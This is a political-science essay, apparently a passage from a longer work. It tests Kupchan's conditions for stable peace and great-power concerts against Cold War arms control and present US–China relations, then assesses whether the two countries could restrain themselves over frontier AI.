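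In *Between Two Orders*, Kupchan gives the main reason for including autocracies, which is that democracies' share of the world economy is shrinking. The United States and its democratic allies produced almost 70% of world output after the Cold War, and he expects the Western democracies' share to fall below 40% by 2060. If that is even roughly right, a club of democracies will be too small to manage most global problems. Kupchan still hopes democracies will eventually outperform their rivals, but he does not think the world can wait for that before organising itself.

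### Has Kupchan contradicted himself?

Kupchan uses the Concert of Europe to support two arguments. In 2010, he classed it as a security community, which in his theory requires compatible social orders and cultural commonality. In 2021, he and Haass used it as a model for six powers that differ far more in religion, ethnicity and economic organisation than Austria and Russia did. These six probably cannot copy the Concert if it needed the 2010 conditions, but if it did not need them, it is poor evidence that they are necessary.

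The simplest answer is that the Concert was never a security community, which the historical record partly supports. According to Lascurettes, the Concert's shared norms hardly reached beyond a small group of statesmen, and its members often threatened one another in meetings, though they seldom carried out the threats. A security community needs a shared identity among publics as well as elites, so the Concert fell well short of being one. Some of its most useful habits also required no sense of kinship. For example, members took care never to humiliate a great power in public, and they would not invite a lesser state to a meeting if it was an enemy of one of the five.

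If we reclassify the Concert in this way, the 2021 proposal no longer contradicts the 2010 theory, because the proposal aims for much less than stable peace. Haass and Kupchan expect the members of their proposed concert to keep competing for rank and security, and hope mainly that regular talks will make surprise moves rarer. The members would not need integrated societies or publics that think of one another as kin.

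That makes the two positions consistent, but it doesn't show that a concert of very different states would work. Haass and Kupchan suggest that a concert might have averted the civil wars in Yugoslavia and Rwanda, or at least made them far less bloody. But the great powers in the Contact Group agreed on a map for Bosnia a year before the massacre at Srebrenica and could not agree to impose it, which is a reason to expect less from a concert.

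### Patrick and Goddard on the new concerts

Stewart Patrick, then a colleague of both men at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought their nostalgia for the nineteenth century was misplaced. In *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*, he calls a concert anachronistic and warns that it could create more problems than it solves.

The objection that a concert is an old idea matters only if relevant conditions have changed. One important change is that small states have more ways to resist. In 1831, five ambassadors could declare Belgium neutral without worrying much about what the rest of the world thought. Haass and Kupchan concede that their plan reinforces hierarchy and gives up broad representation for effectiveness. But it also relies on other states, working through the United Nations and similar bodies, to carry out much of what the six members decide. Those states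 may not cooperate with decisions they had no part in, and the concert would then lose some of the effectiveness it gave up representation to gain.

Stacie Goddard, one of the sharper reviewers of Kupchan's 2010 book, made a different case in "The Rise and Fall of Great-Power Competition", a 2025 lead article in *Foreign Affairs* (Saltzman Institute, 2025; text reproduced in Vandenbroeck, *Great Power Competition Returned*). She argued that Donald Trump had stopped trying to beat China and Russia and now wanted to manage the world with their leaders. She called this collusion, in which a few strongmen divide up territory and impose order on everyone else.

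She gave several reasons why this might end badly:

- Spheres of influence are hard to draw. Austria and Prussia clashed over the German Confederation even when the Concert was at its height, and modern supply chains cross any line that leaders might agree on.
- A concert can hide ideological conflict without reducing it. If China crushed Taiwan's democracy by force, many Americans would object even if their president did not.
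- People on the receiving end fight back. The revolutionaries whom the great powers suppressed after 1815 were strong enough by 1848 to rise across the continent.
- Middle powers such as Japan and India have their own institutions and partners, and see little reason to accept that the great powers have special rights.

Goddard also doubted that Trump had the skill for it. She compared him with Napoleon III, the French emperor who thought he could exploit the Concert but was repeatedly outmanoeuvred by Bismarck.

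Her point about public opinion is the least certain. She cites a March 2025 poll in which 47% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the war in Ukraine, but she admits that he had not suffered politically for reversing American policy. She is more convincing about spheres of influence. Haass and Kupchan say that their concert would not approve such spheres, but they acknowledge that members of the original concert had a right of oversight in their own neighbourhoods. The five members stayed on good terms partly by deferring to one another in those areas.

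Even so, Goddard does not reject concerts altogether. She calls nearly forty years of peace after 1815 a stunning achievement, and credits it to leaders who shared an interest in governing the continent and avoiding another catastrophic war. They also had informal rules and regular forums for discussion. She mainly objects to great powers managing other people's countries for their own benefit. Two powers that limit only their own weapons do not need to assign anyone a sphere of influence, and she says a revival of arms control would be welcome.

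### Miller on which states form concerts

Benjamin Miller offers the strongest theoretical reason to think that similarity matters even for a concert. In *Explaining the emergence of great power concerts*, he argues that whether a concert forms depends on attributes of the states themselves, such as regime type and ideology, because these produce the shared norms and values that make a concert possible. He finds the number of great powers irrelevant. If having fewer players made cooperation easier, the two Cold War superpowers should have formed a concert more easily than the five powers of 1815, but they never formed one.

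Miller accepts that dissimilar states can cooperate. His earlier work distinguishes crisis management, which he links to features of the international system, from the joint resolution of conflicts, which he links to the attributes of states. On this view, two hostile governments can stop a confrontation from turning into war, but will struggle to settle the dispute behind it.

The comparison between 1815 and the Cold War is at most suggestive, because the two periods differ in many other ways, including nuclear weapons and the shared experience of fighting Napoleon. The Concert's members were also divided over liberal revolutions, so "similar attributes" cannot mean similar governments. The phrase is better read as meaning that the five agreed on what an acceptable international order looked like, one of the preconditions the Kupchan brothers set in 1991. Miller's notes list their article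 among the works that explain the Concert by ideological consensus. Governments can agree on international order while disagreeing about parliaments, but a government that fears for its survival at home may struggle to separate the two questions.

So a general concert probably needs its members to have something in common, though less than stable peace does. A narrower form of restraint might need even less.

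### Thin restraint and deep restraint

Restraint is thin when rivals avoid particular actions because they fear the consequences, but still regard each other as dangerous and keep checking each other's behavior. It is deep when a state no longer considers using its power against the other, so checking comes to seem pointless. Britain, for example, withdrew its last regular troops from Canada in 1906 without asking to inspect American military bases.

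Kupchan's conditions are for deep restraint. A concert lies somewhere between thin and deep restraint, because its members watch one another but also try to govern a whole range of disputes by common rules. The United States and the Soviet Union practised thin restraint for decades despite having so little in common, so their case is the best test of how much similarity thin restraint requires.

### What the superpowers limited and how they checked

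The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a nuclear test ban in 1958. Their main problem was underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors in the Soviet Union, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev was offering no more than three.

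The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had meanwhile frightened both leaders. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. The negotiators then dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished in less than two weeks. The treaty needed no inspectors, because an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders.

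In 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, because a country that could shoot down most of a retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The second agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 launchers and the United States 1,710, because the United States was ahead in bombers and in the number of warheads per missile.

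| Agreement | What it limited | How the two sides checked | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Air samples, seismographs and satellites | Underground tests |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences, to two sites each and later one | Satellites and a joint commission | Laboratory research |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and a joint commission | Bombers and the number of warheads on each missile |
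| SALT II (1979) | Equal totals of launchers and bombers | Satellites, shared data and limits on coding the signals from missile tests | Medium-range missiles |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | On-site inspectors and shared data | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and long-range missiles |

Satellites made the agreements of 1972 possible. A missile silo is large and takes many months to build, so a country could count its rival's silos from space. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were meant to observe. When something looked suspicious, the two sides discussed it in private through a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. The Americans asked about some new Soviet silos, which turned out to be for launch control. The Soviets complained about shelters the Americans had put over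 their own silos during construction work.

The US Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after Carter and Brezhnev signed it. Both governments still largely kept to its limits until 1986, when the United States exceeded them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in West Germany. Four years later, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. By June 1991, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction and could visit bases at short notice. American monitors also lived outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. Soviet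 monitors lived outside a plant in Utah.

### What the two sides had in common

By Kupchan's standards, the United States and the Soviet Union had no real prospect of stable peace, and they never reached it. The American economy rested on private ownership, which the Soviet Union had nearly abolished. Each government taught its citizens that the other's system threatened humanity. Yet they negotiated limits on their most important weapons and mostly complied with them.

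Similarity did not even help Moscow much with its own ally. In July 1963, while the test ban negotiators were finishing their work, a Chinese delegation was in Moscow trying to repair relations between the Chinese and Soviet communist parties. Those talks failed, and Beijing denounced Khrushchev's test ban agreement with his capitalist enemy as a fraud.

Arms control did not need compatible social orders because it involved so little integration. No class of Americans lost income or standing because the Soviet Union stopped adding missile silos. Nixon and Brezhnev's governments also signed a trade agreement in 1972, but Congress made normal tariffs conditional on freer emigration from the Soviet Union, mainly for Jews. Moscow cancelled the agreement in January 1975, while the arms talks continued. Kupchan's theory predicts this timing, although Congress was objecting to how the Soviet government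 treated its citizens, not protecting a group that stood to lose from trade.

The superpowers also tried something closer to a concert. At the 1972 summit, they promised in a statement of "Basic Principles" to exercise restraint and not to seek unilateral advantage at each other's expense. The following year they backed opposite sides in a Middle Eastern war, and the United States put its forces on nuclear alert when Brezhnev threatened to send in troops. By 1975 they were backing opposite sides in Angola. The general promise soon had little effect, although the specific limits on missiles held. This fits Miller's argument well, since two states with opposed ideologies could avoid a war but could not manage the world's conflicts together.

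The United States and the Soviet Union did share a fear of nuclear war, and each could check what the other was doing. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Jervis thought that only a great war could make powers fear conflict enough to form a concert, but nuclear weapons and the Cuban missile crisis evidently created enough fear for limited restraint.

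The INF Treaty is weaker evidence than the earlier agreements, because Soviet leaders' ideology had begun to change. Moscow had resisted inspections for decades and accepted them only under Gorbachev, whose "new thinking" held that security had to be mutual. Miller cites research that Gorbachev also saw American intentions more positively than his predecessors had. He also notes that balance-of-power theorists could attribute the cooperation of the late 1980s to Soviet weakness. Either way, some change in ideology may be necessary before a closed state opens its factories to inspectors. But the Soviet Union of 1987 was still a one-party state with a planned economy, so compatible social orders were not necessary.

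### Where thin restraint failed

These agreements left the two sides free to compete in other ways. After 1963, they carried out well over a thousand nuclear tests underground. After 1972, they kept within their limits on launchers but fitted more warheads to each missile, so the same number of missiles could hit more targets. Sceptics can reasonably argue that the governments mostly gave up what they did not badly want.

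Thin restraint also depends heavily on verification. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, for example, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no inspection system. Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organisation, employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on weapons research.

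In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove anything until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, a belief nobody could have disproved without inspections.

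A simple calculation shows why governments might keep one treaty and break another. Suppose that a government gains *G* from cheating if nobody notices and loses *L* if it is caught, and that the chance of being caught is *p*. Cheating pays on average if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the loss from being caught is three times the gain from cheating, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 25%. Missile silos were almost certain to be detected. Biological weapons were much less likely to be, because a laboratory that grows anthrax looks the same from above as one that makes vaccines. The outside of a data centre reveals just as little about the work inside.

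Detecting a violation is not enough if the penalty is small. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and faced little penalty for years. The Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to tear the radar down only in 1989, after Washington had refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while it stood.

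The INF Treaty eventually failed as well. Inspection rights ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019. By then Russia had private property, a stock market and a class of rich businessmen, so its social order was more like that of the United States than the Soviet Union's had been when Gorbachev signed the treaty.

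## The United States and China measured against the three conditions

In a stable peace, war between the two sides is unthinkable. The United States and China fail that test, since Chivvis (2024) judged that their hostility had made war thinkable and perhaps even likely within a decade. But they fall further short of some of Kupchan's three conditions than of others, and their position on some has changed considerably since he wrote.

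### Checks on the leaders

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks experts to rate every country's institutions. Its Liberal Democracy Index combines the quality of elections, checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties into a score from 0 to 1. According to the Pew Research Center, the United States consistently scored 0.80 or higher until 2017. In 2025 it scored 0.57, its lowest since 1965. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the score fell 24% in that year alone, moving the country from 20th to 51st of 179. China has scored about 0.04 in recent years.

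A fall of 24% implies that the American score was about 0.75 in 2024. The gap with China therefore shrank by about a quarter in a year, from roughly 0.71 to 0.53. This made the two countries more alike, but it counts against peace because Kupchan's first condition concerns how much rulers are restrained.

The decline was steepest in the institutions that matter most to his argument. Pew reports that V-Dem's measures of legislative and judicial constraints on the president fell to their lowest levels in over 100 years. Elections contributed little to the decline, partly because the American election indicators for 2025 still describe the 2024 vote, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*. Verfassungsblog notes that the country retains free and fair elections.

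Expert ratings involve judgement, so differences in the second decimal place mean little. These ratings also cover only 2025, so they don't reflect the Supreme Court's ruling in February 2026 that the emergency law behind many of Donald Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. That ruling shows that the courts can still stop a president on a matter he cares about.

China has no independent courts or competitive elections. The checks on its leaders were informal: after Mao's death, senior Communist Party officials shared power to prevent another leader from dominating them. Kahler (2026) writes in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* that Xi Jinping has dismantled this collective rule. Xi removed his term limits, packed the leadership with loyalists and purged rivals. The purges have reached the party elite and, most recently, the military command.

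Jessica Weeks found that threats by single-party states are much more credible than threats by personal dictators. China was probably closer to collective party rule 15 years ago and is probably closer to personal dictatorship now. This is hard to confirm because officials who could remove a leader have good reason to hide it. But even if such a check exists, it does little to make a promise believable if foreigners cannot see it.

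Kahler thinks the United States has developed a version of the same problem. He quotes the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders, who wrote that in foreign policy the presidency now has "the characteristics of a personalist dictatorship".

### Transparency and broken promises

The two countries still differ greatly in how much outsiders can see of their governments' workings. Foreign diplomats can follow American arguments about China in congressional hearings, court filings and leaks to newspapers. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, disappeared from public view in August 2023 and lost his post two months later without explanation.

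Openness reassures a rival only if it reveals benign intentions. Many of the Chinese scholars Leonard interviewed for *A New World Order?* (2026) believe that Washington has moved from a mixture of engagement and containment to total competition. They could reach this conclusion from public statements alone, since American politicians of both parties say much the same.

Neither government has a good record of keeping its commitments. Aydıntaşbaş, Hass and colleagues (2026), in *Who(se) rules?*, point out that Trump put tariffs on Canada and Mexico despite a trade agreement he had renegotiated and signed. They also write that China has used legal, quasi-legal and "blatantly illegal" means to distort the law of the sea in the western Pacific. In a January 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. It bought less than 60% of the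 total it had committed to buy, although the pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall.

In his 2010 talk, Kupchan worried more about whether Congress would accept agreements than about whether American diplomats could reach them. He thought the country was more divided than at any time since the nineteenth century. In 2026 he told Georgetown SFS that the old bipartisan compact had collapsed and that foreign policy therefore swings widely whenever power changes hands.

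Checks on the US president are now often too weak to hold him to a promise, but a third of the Senate plus one can still stop him from turning that promise into a treaty. Xi faces no such obstacle at home, so he could probably make a large concession quickly and withdraw it just as quickly.

### Who would gain or lose from closer ties

The two countries' social orders differ most clearly in how wealth relates to political power. Chinese officials usually say private companies account for more than 60% of national output and 80% of urban jobs. But the state owns the largest banks and most of the energy and telecommunications industries, and the Communist Party has committees inside private firms. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

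Wealthy Americans have much stronger legal protection and much more influence over government. The richest 10% of households hold over two-thirds of the country's wealth, and the top 1% hold 31%, according to figures in Kupchan's *Between Two Orders*.

Even so, the two economies have far more in common than the American and Soviet ones did. The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* treats them as two kinds of capitalism, one liberal and one run by the state. The American kind has become slightly less liberal. In August 2025, the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel.

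The compatibility of the two social orders depends on which groups would both lose from integration and be able to stop it. The table gives rough estimates for a large opening of trade and investment.

| Group | What a large opening would bring | Power to block it |
|---|---|---|
| American farmers, retailers and investors | A bigger market and cheaper goods | Moderate |
| American manufacturing workers and their towns | More foreign competition | High, because many live in states that decide elections |
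| American security officials | More spying and dependence on a rival | High |
| Chinese exporters and private firms | Customers, capital and technology | Low |
| Chinese state companies in protected industries | Foreign competition | Moderate |
| Chinese Communist Party leaders | Growth, but also foreign ideas and independent wealth | Decisive |

Something like this has already happened. Kahler describes how competition from Chinese imports damaged particular American communities, and those communities became one base of support for leaders who attacked the system. In China the shock was political, because years of openness had brought corruption and loosened the party's control. Factions concerned with security backed Xi when he reasserted that control.

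This is better evidence for Kupchan's mechanism than the Sino-Soviet split. Identifiable groups objected after contact between the societies had grown, as he would expect. The American side fits his mechanism less well, because the dominant American business groups mostly profited from China and lobbied for more trade. The workers who lost out had little economic power but considerable influence as voters. Elections can evidently give a veto to people whom Kupchan's account of social order would leave out.

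The ethnic side of social order has affected US–China relations mainly through disputes over human rights. The Ideas Letter puts the number of Uyghurs and other Muslims that China detained in Xinjiang at about a million. In 2021 Congress banned most imports from the region. Americans objected to how Beijing treated its own citizens, much as they had objected to the Soviet Union's treatment of Jews in the 1970s.

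### What decades of trade did

In the opening chapter of his book, which the Council on Foreign Relations reproduces, Kupchan argues that the prevailing wisdom was mistaken to see trade links, such as those between the United States and China, as investments in peace.

The United States and China traded heavily even as their relations worsened. Feldman (2013), in *Read an Excerpt of Noah Feldman's 'Cool War'*, counted $500 billion in annual trade, $1.2 trillion of American government debt held by China and 194,000 Chinese students at American universities. Trade in goods reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022, when relations were worse than they had been for decades. According to The National Interest's *Could the United States and China be Rivalry Partners?*, Washington had concluded after a quarter of a century of trying to integrate China that its supposed partner was an adversary.

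James Mann and Aaron Friedberg had expected this, and both their forecasts have held up well. ChinaFile's *The Chinese World Order* (2017) recalls that Mann, a journalist, mocked the belief that commerce would make China democratic as "the Soothing Scenario" and predicted that China would remain authoritarian. According to Khong's *Primacy or World Order?*, Friedberg warned in 2011 that a richer China that was still not a liberal democracy would become a more open and dangerous rival.

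The record strongly supports the claim that trade alone does not end a rivalry. It is less informative about Kupchan's view that trade helps once diplomacy has opened the way, because diplomacy did come first. Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972 and the two governments established full relations in 1979, before trade took off. A defender of Kupchan can answer that the opening was an alignment against Moscow, that it left the dispute over Taiwan unresolved, and that the shared enemy vanished in 1991. This is a fair reading, but it would be more convincing if somebody had said in advance how much reconciliation is needed before trade can help.

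A simpler explanation is that trade helped make China powerful, and the United States would probably have worried about a rival of that size whatever its social order.

Trade did give each side a way to hurt the other. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to well over 100%, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In October, after another round of threats, Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce. This restraint was thin, since both sides held back because continuing would have been expensive, and it did not make them any friendlier.

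### How the two peoples see each other

The United States and China have little of the ethnic, racial or religious overlap that Kupchan thinks makes a story of kinship easy to tell. The political scientist Graham Allison argues that "civilizational incompatibility" makes their rivalry worse and rapprochement harder.

However, Kupchan's approach has not predicted East Asian alignments very well. In the theoretical chapter of his 2010 book, he suggested that China and Japan might anchor a security community in the region better than the United States could. Sixteen years later, China and Japan are bitter rivals, and Japan relies on its American alliance partly for protection against China. The two countries' cultural closeness has not outweighed Japan's fear of Chinese power or China's memories of Japan's invasion.

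Public opinion in both countries is hostile but not fixed. In a Pew survey of 3,605 American adults in March 2025, 77% had an unfavourable view of China, down from 81% a year earlier, and 33% called it an enemy, down from 42%. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing asked Chinese people to rate other countries from 1 to 5. The average rating for the United States rose from 1.85 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025. Japan's average was lower in both years.

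People in China may be cautious about what they tell pollsters, so the Chinese numbers are less reliable. Still, both publics became somewhat less hostile within about a year, too quickly for changes in ethnicity or religion to explain the shift. Opinion seems to depend at least partly on what politicians and the news media are saying, which gives leaders some room to improve it. However, leaders have less personal contact between Americans and Chinese to build on than before. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from a peak of about 370,000 in 2019–2020 to about 266,000 in 2024–2025.

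### Chinese ideas of great-power relations

Official Chinese rhetoric makes friendship difficult. Xi speaks of "great changes unseen in a century", a phrase that recalls the decades when foreign powers carved up a weak China. Leonard found very few Chinese articles that used the phrase before 2017, about 3,700 in 2018 and around 40,000 by the end of 2022. Much of this writing describes a struggle for survival. Wang Honggang, of a think tank closely linked to the Ministry of State Security, predicted in 2019 that the United States would have the upper hand at first but that China would probably prevail.

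The aims behind this language are more defensive than it suggests. The thinkers in Leonard's account want China to get through a long period of disorder, not to replace the United States as the world's policeman. Columbia SIPA's *What China Wants* (2027) summarises a similar argument by Jessica Chen Weiss, who sees sovereignty, security and development as the main drivers of Chinese policy and thinks they often conflict.

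China also wants recognition as an equal. This is closer to the identity that Bruce Cronin associates with concerts than to kinship. In 2013 Xi proposed to Barack Obama a "new type" of great-power relations, based on mutual respect and avoiding confrontation. Washington lost interest, partly because respecting what Beijing calls its core interests could have meant making concessions on Taiwan.

A "G-2", the joint oversight that Haass and Kupchan rejected, has limited appeal in Beijing. Premier Wen Jiabao rejected the idea in 2009. Trump revived the label in October 2025, when he announced his meeting with Xi as a gathering of the G2. But China tells smaller countries that it will protect them from the diktats of great powers and that it wants to "democratize international relations". A public partnership to run the world would make those claims hard to believe, so Beijing probably prefers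 to have the status without the title.

Non-interference has been a stated principle of Chinese diplomacy since the 1950s, and some Americans now favour something similar. In *America's grand strategy for a multipolar world* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Thomas Graham argues that Washington should accept other major powers as they are, without questioning their leaders' legitimacy or trying to transform them. This resembles the bargain Kupchan credits with holding the Concert of Europe together.

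The bargain would be harder to strike today because the two sides disagree about what counts as interference. The powers of 1815 had agreed on most of Europe's borders. Beijing considers Taiwan a domestic matter, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons. A general promise not to interfere would not settle this dispute.

### Nationalism and strongman rule

The Ideas Letter argues that no major power is now trying to spread a universal ideology. During the Cold War, each superpower thought its system should govern the world. Today's powers pursue material interests, which are easier to divide. George W. Bush's 2006 security strategy called promoting democracy the most effective long-term way to prevent conflict. The American strategy of November 2025 uses "interests" and related words 45 times and "ideology" and its variants only six times.

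Counting words is a crude method, but the change is real. If Mark Haas is right that leaders fear states whose beliefs might inspire a revolt at home, an American government that has stopped promoting democracy should frighten Beijing less. But the fear remains. Xi concluded that engagement with the West had weakened the party, and American books, universities and films can weaken it even if no official in Washington intends it.

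Kahler agrees that the Cold War's universal appeals have faded, but he draws a gloomier conclusion. Nationalist leaders tend to see international rules as limits on their country's power. They have also taken personal control of foreign policy. He thinks that, as a result, officials can no longer restrain the leader, other governments stop believing the leader's commitments, and advisers who owe their careers to the leader pass on only welcome news. He cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the trade escalation between the United States and China as results.

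Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different stages of cooperation. The decline of missionary ideology makes it easier to start talks, and a leader who dominates the government can make a first concession with little resistance. Strongman rule becomes a problem later, when an agreement has to survive bad information, a change of mood or a successor. Kupchan wrote in 2010 that partnerships among non-democracies were generally "temporary marriages of convenience". That warning also applies increasingly to Washington's agreements as American foreign policy becomes more personal.

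The absence of universal ideology does not guarantee peace. The Ideas Letter itself points out that the last comparable division of the world into spheres of influence ended in the First World War, and that the powers of the Concert of Europe shared a diplomatic culture that today's powers lack.

### Kupchan's verdicts

Near the end of his 2010 book, Kupchan wrote that rapprochement between the United States and China was not futile, but that serious differences of social order and culture made it unlikely to come as easily or go as far as the one between the United States and Britain. Stacie Goddard, in the reviews by Taliaferro and colleagues, called this "rather vague" and complained that the theory gave policy makers no clear idea of how culture would affect the relationship or how the two sides might build a common identity. In reply, Kupchan defended his advice in general terms but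 said nothing more about China.

Goddard's complaint is justified. Britain and the United States became about as close as two separate countries can, so almost any outcome between the United States and China would fit Kupchan's prediction. The prediction is also consistent only with the weaker version of his theory. Under the strong version, he should have predicted that rapprochement between the United States and China would fail.

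His theory supports a more precise forecast that trouble should come when the two societies begin to integrate. Their history since 1972 looks much like this.

In 2026 Kupchan asks for less. He writes in *Between Two Orders* that China, Russia and other autocracies will have to "live comfortably alongside liberal democracies", and that all countries will have to tolerate differences over values to cooperate. Part of this dates from 2010, when he said that the West could not simply invite China into its own institutions and would have to negotiate some new norms. He has not claimed that the United States and China now meet his conditions.

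He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) doubt that even toleration depends on such conditions. In *Understanding change in times of crises*, they think the shift of power between the United States and China can stay peaceful because of nuclear deterrence, military technology that favours defence and the growing influence of other states. They do not rule out a war over Taiwan, but they consider a major war unlikely.

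### A graded score

The scores below are rough judgements on a scale from 0 (condition absent) to 4 (condition very strong). Two earlier pairs of powers serve as reference points, one that reached stable peace and one that managed only arms control.

| Condition | Britain and the United States, 1900 | United States and Soviet Union, 1972 | United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutionalized restraint | 3 for each | United States 3, Soviet Union 2 | United States 2 and falling, China 1 |
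| Compatible social orders | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cultural commonality | 4 | 2 | 1 |

China scores below the Soviet Union of 1972 on restraint because Leonid Brezhnev, whose colleagues had removed his predecessor, was more constrained by them than Xi appears to be by his. This score is the least certain in the table, since outsiders know little about what Xi's colleagues could do. China and the United States get a 1 on social order because both have large private sectors, but powerful groups in each would resist a deep opening. They score low on culture by Kupchan's measures of ethnicity, race and religion. His expectation about China and Japan proved wrong, which is a reason to give that row the least weight.

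## Whether the differences rule out restraint over frontier AI

The argument that the United States and China cannot restrain themselves over frontier AI has three premises:

1. Restraint over frontier AI requires a concert.
2. A concert requires institutionalized restraint, compatible social orders and cultural commonality.
3. The United States and China lack these conditions.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The third is roughly right, though the two countries scored low on the conditions, not zero. Xi Jinping said in Washington in September 2026 that they have different histories, cultures, social systems and development paths, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). The second is much weaker. Kupchan treats institutionalized restraint as merely helpful, and his other two conditions belong to a theory of stable peace,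 which requires far more than a concert does. Whether the first is true depends on what the two governments would be restraining.

### Four degrees of restraint

Governments could restrain themselves over AI in at least four ways, some much more demanding than others.

| Form of restraint | Example | Trust it needs | Inspection it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Warning a rival that a model has got loose on the internet | Enough to believe the message | None |
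| Limits on uses | Leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to humans | A good deal, unless each side wants the limit anyway | Hardly any is possible |
| Shared safety tests | Exchanging methods for finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Enough to believe that the other side will not misuse the methods | None for exchanging methods; access to models for checking results |
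| Caps on development | A ceiling on the computing power for training a model | Little if inspection works, a great deal if it doesn't | Chips, data centres and probably staff |

Incident notices need little more than a reliable line and someone to answer it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But a government that reports an accident admits a weakness, and its rival may suspect that the "accident" was an attack.

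Limits on how AI is used are harder to check than limits on missiles. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Such limits are therefore most believable when each side would want them anyway. A ban on letting machines start a nuclear war without permission is one example, because no leader wants that to happen.

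Caps are different because each government would give up something it wants. Even if both countries accepted the same ceiling on new training runs, the United States would keep its larger stock of advanced chips, so China might see the deal as a mark of lower rank, much as Japanese nationalists saw the naval ratio of 1922.

The first premise is false for incident notices, which don't require a concert. It is also false for caps, which a defender could reasonably call the only serious form of restraint because notices and exchanges of test methods leave the race itself untouched. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers without forming a concert. The stronger objection to AI caps is that nobody may be able to check them, which has little to do with whether the two societies are alike.

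### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round while Biden was president.

That November, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made much the same commitment in 2022, so Washington gave up nothing new. Neither side offered a way to verify compliance. The statement was weak evidence of either government's intentions by Kupchan's own standard, which is that a concession should involve some sacrifice.

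The two governments agreed on less in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. In February 2025, the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI that China and dozens of other countries endorsed in Paris. In July, the two governments published rival AI plans within days of each other. The American plan was titled *Winning the Race*, and China released its plan with a proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation. In February 2026, both governments declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

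Relations on AI began to change when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They also endorsed "strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by it. Kupchan thinks an offer from the stronger side looks like a free choice, but Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators took the American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing the race.

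The first official dialogue took place in September, around the time of Xi's state visit to Washington. The two leaders then agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their governments published almost the same wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

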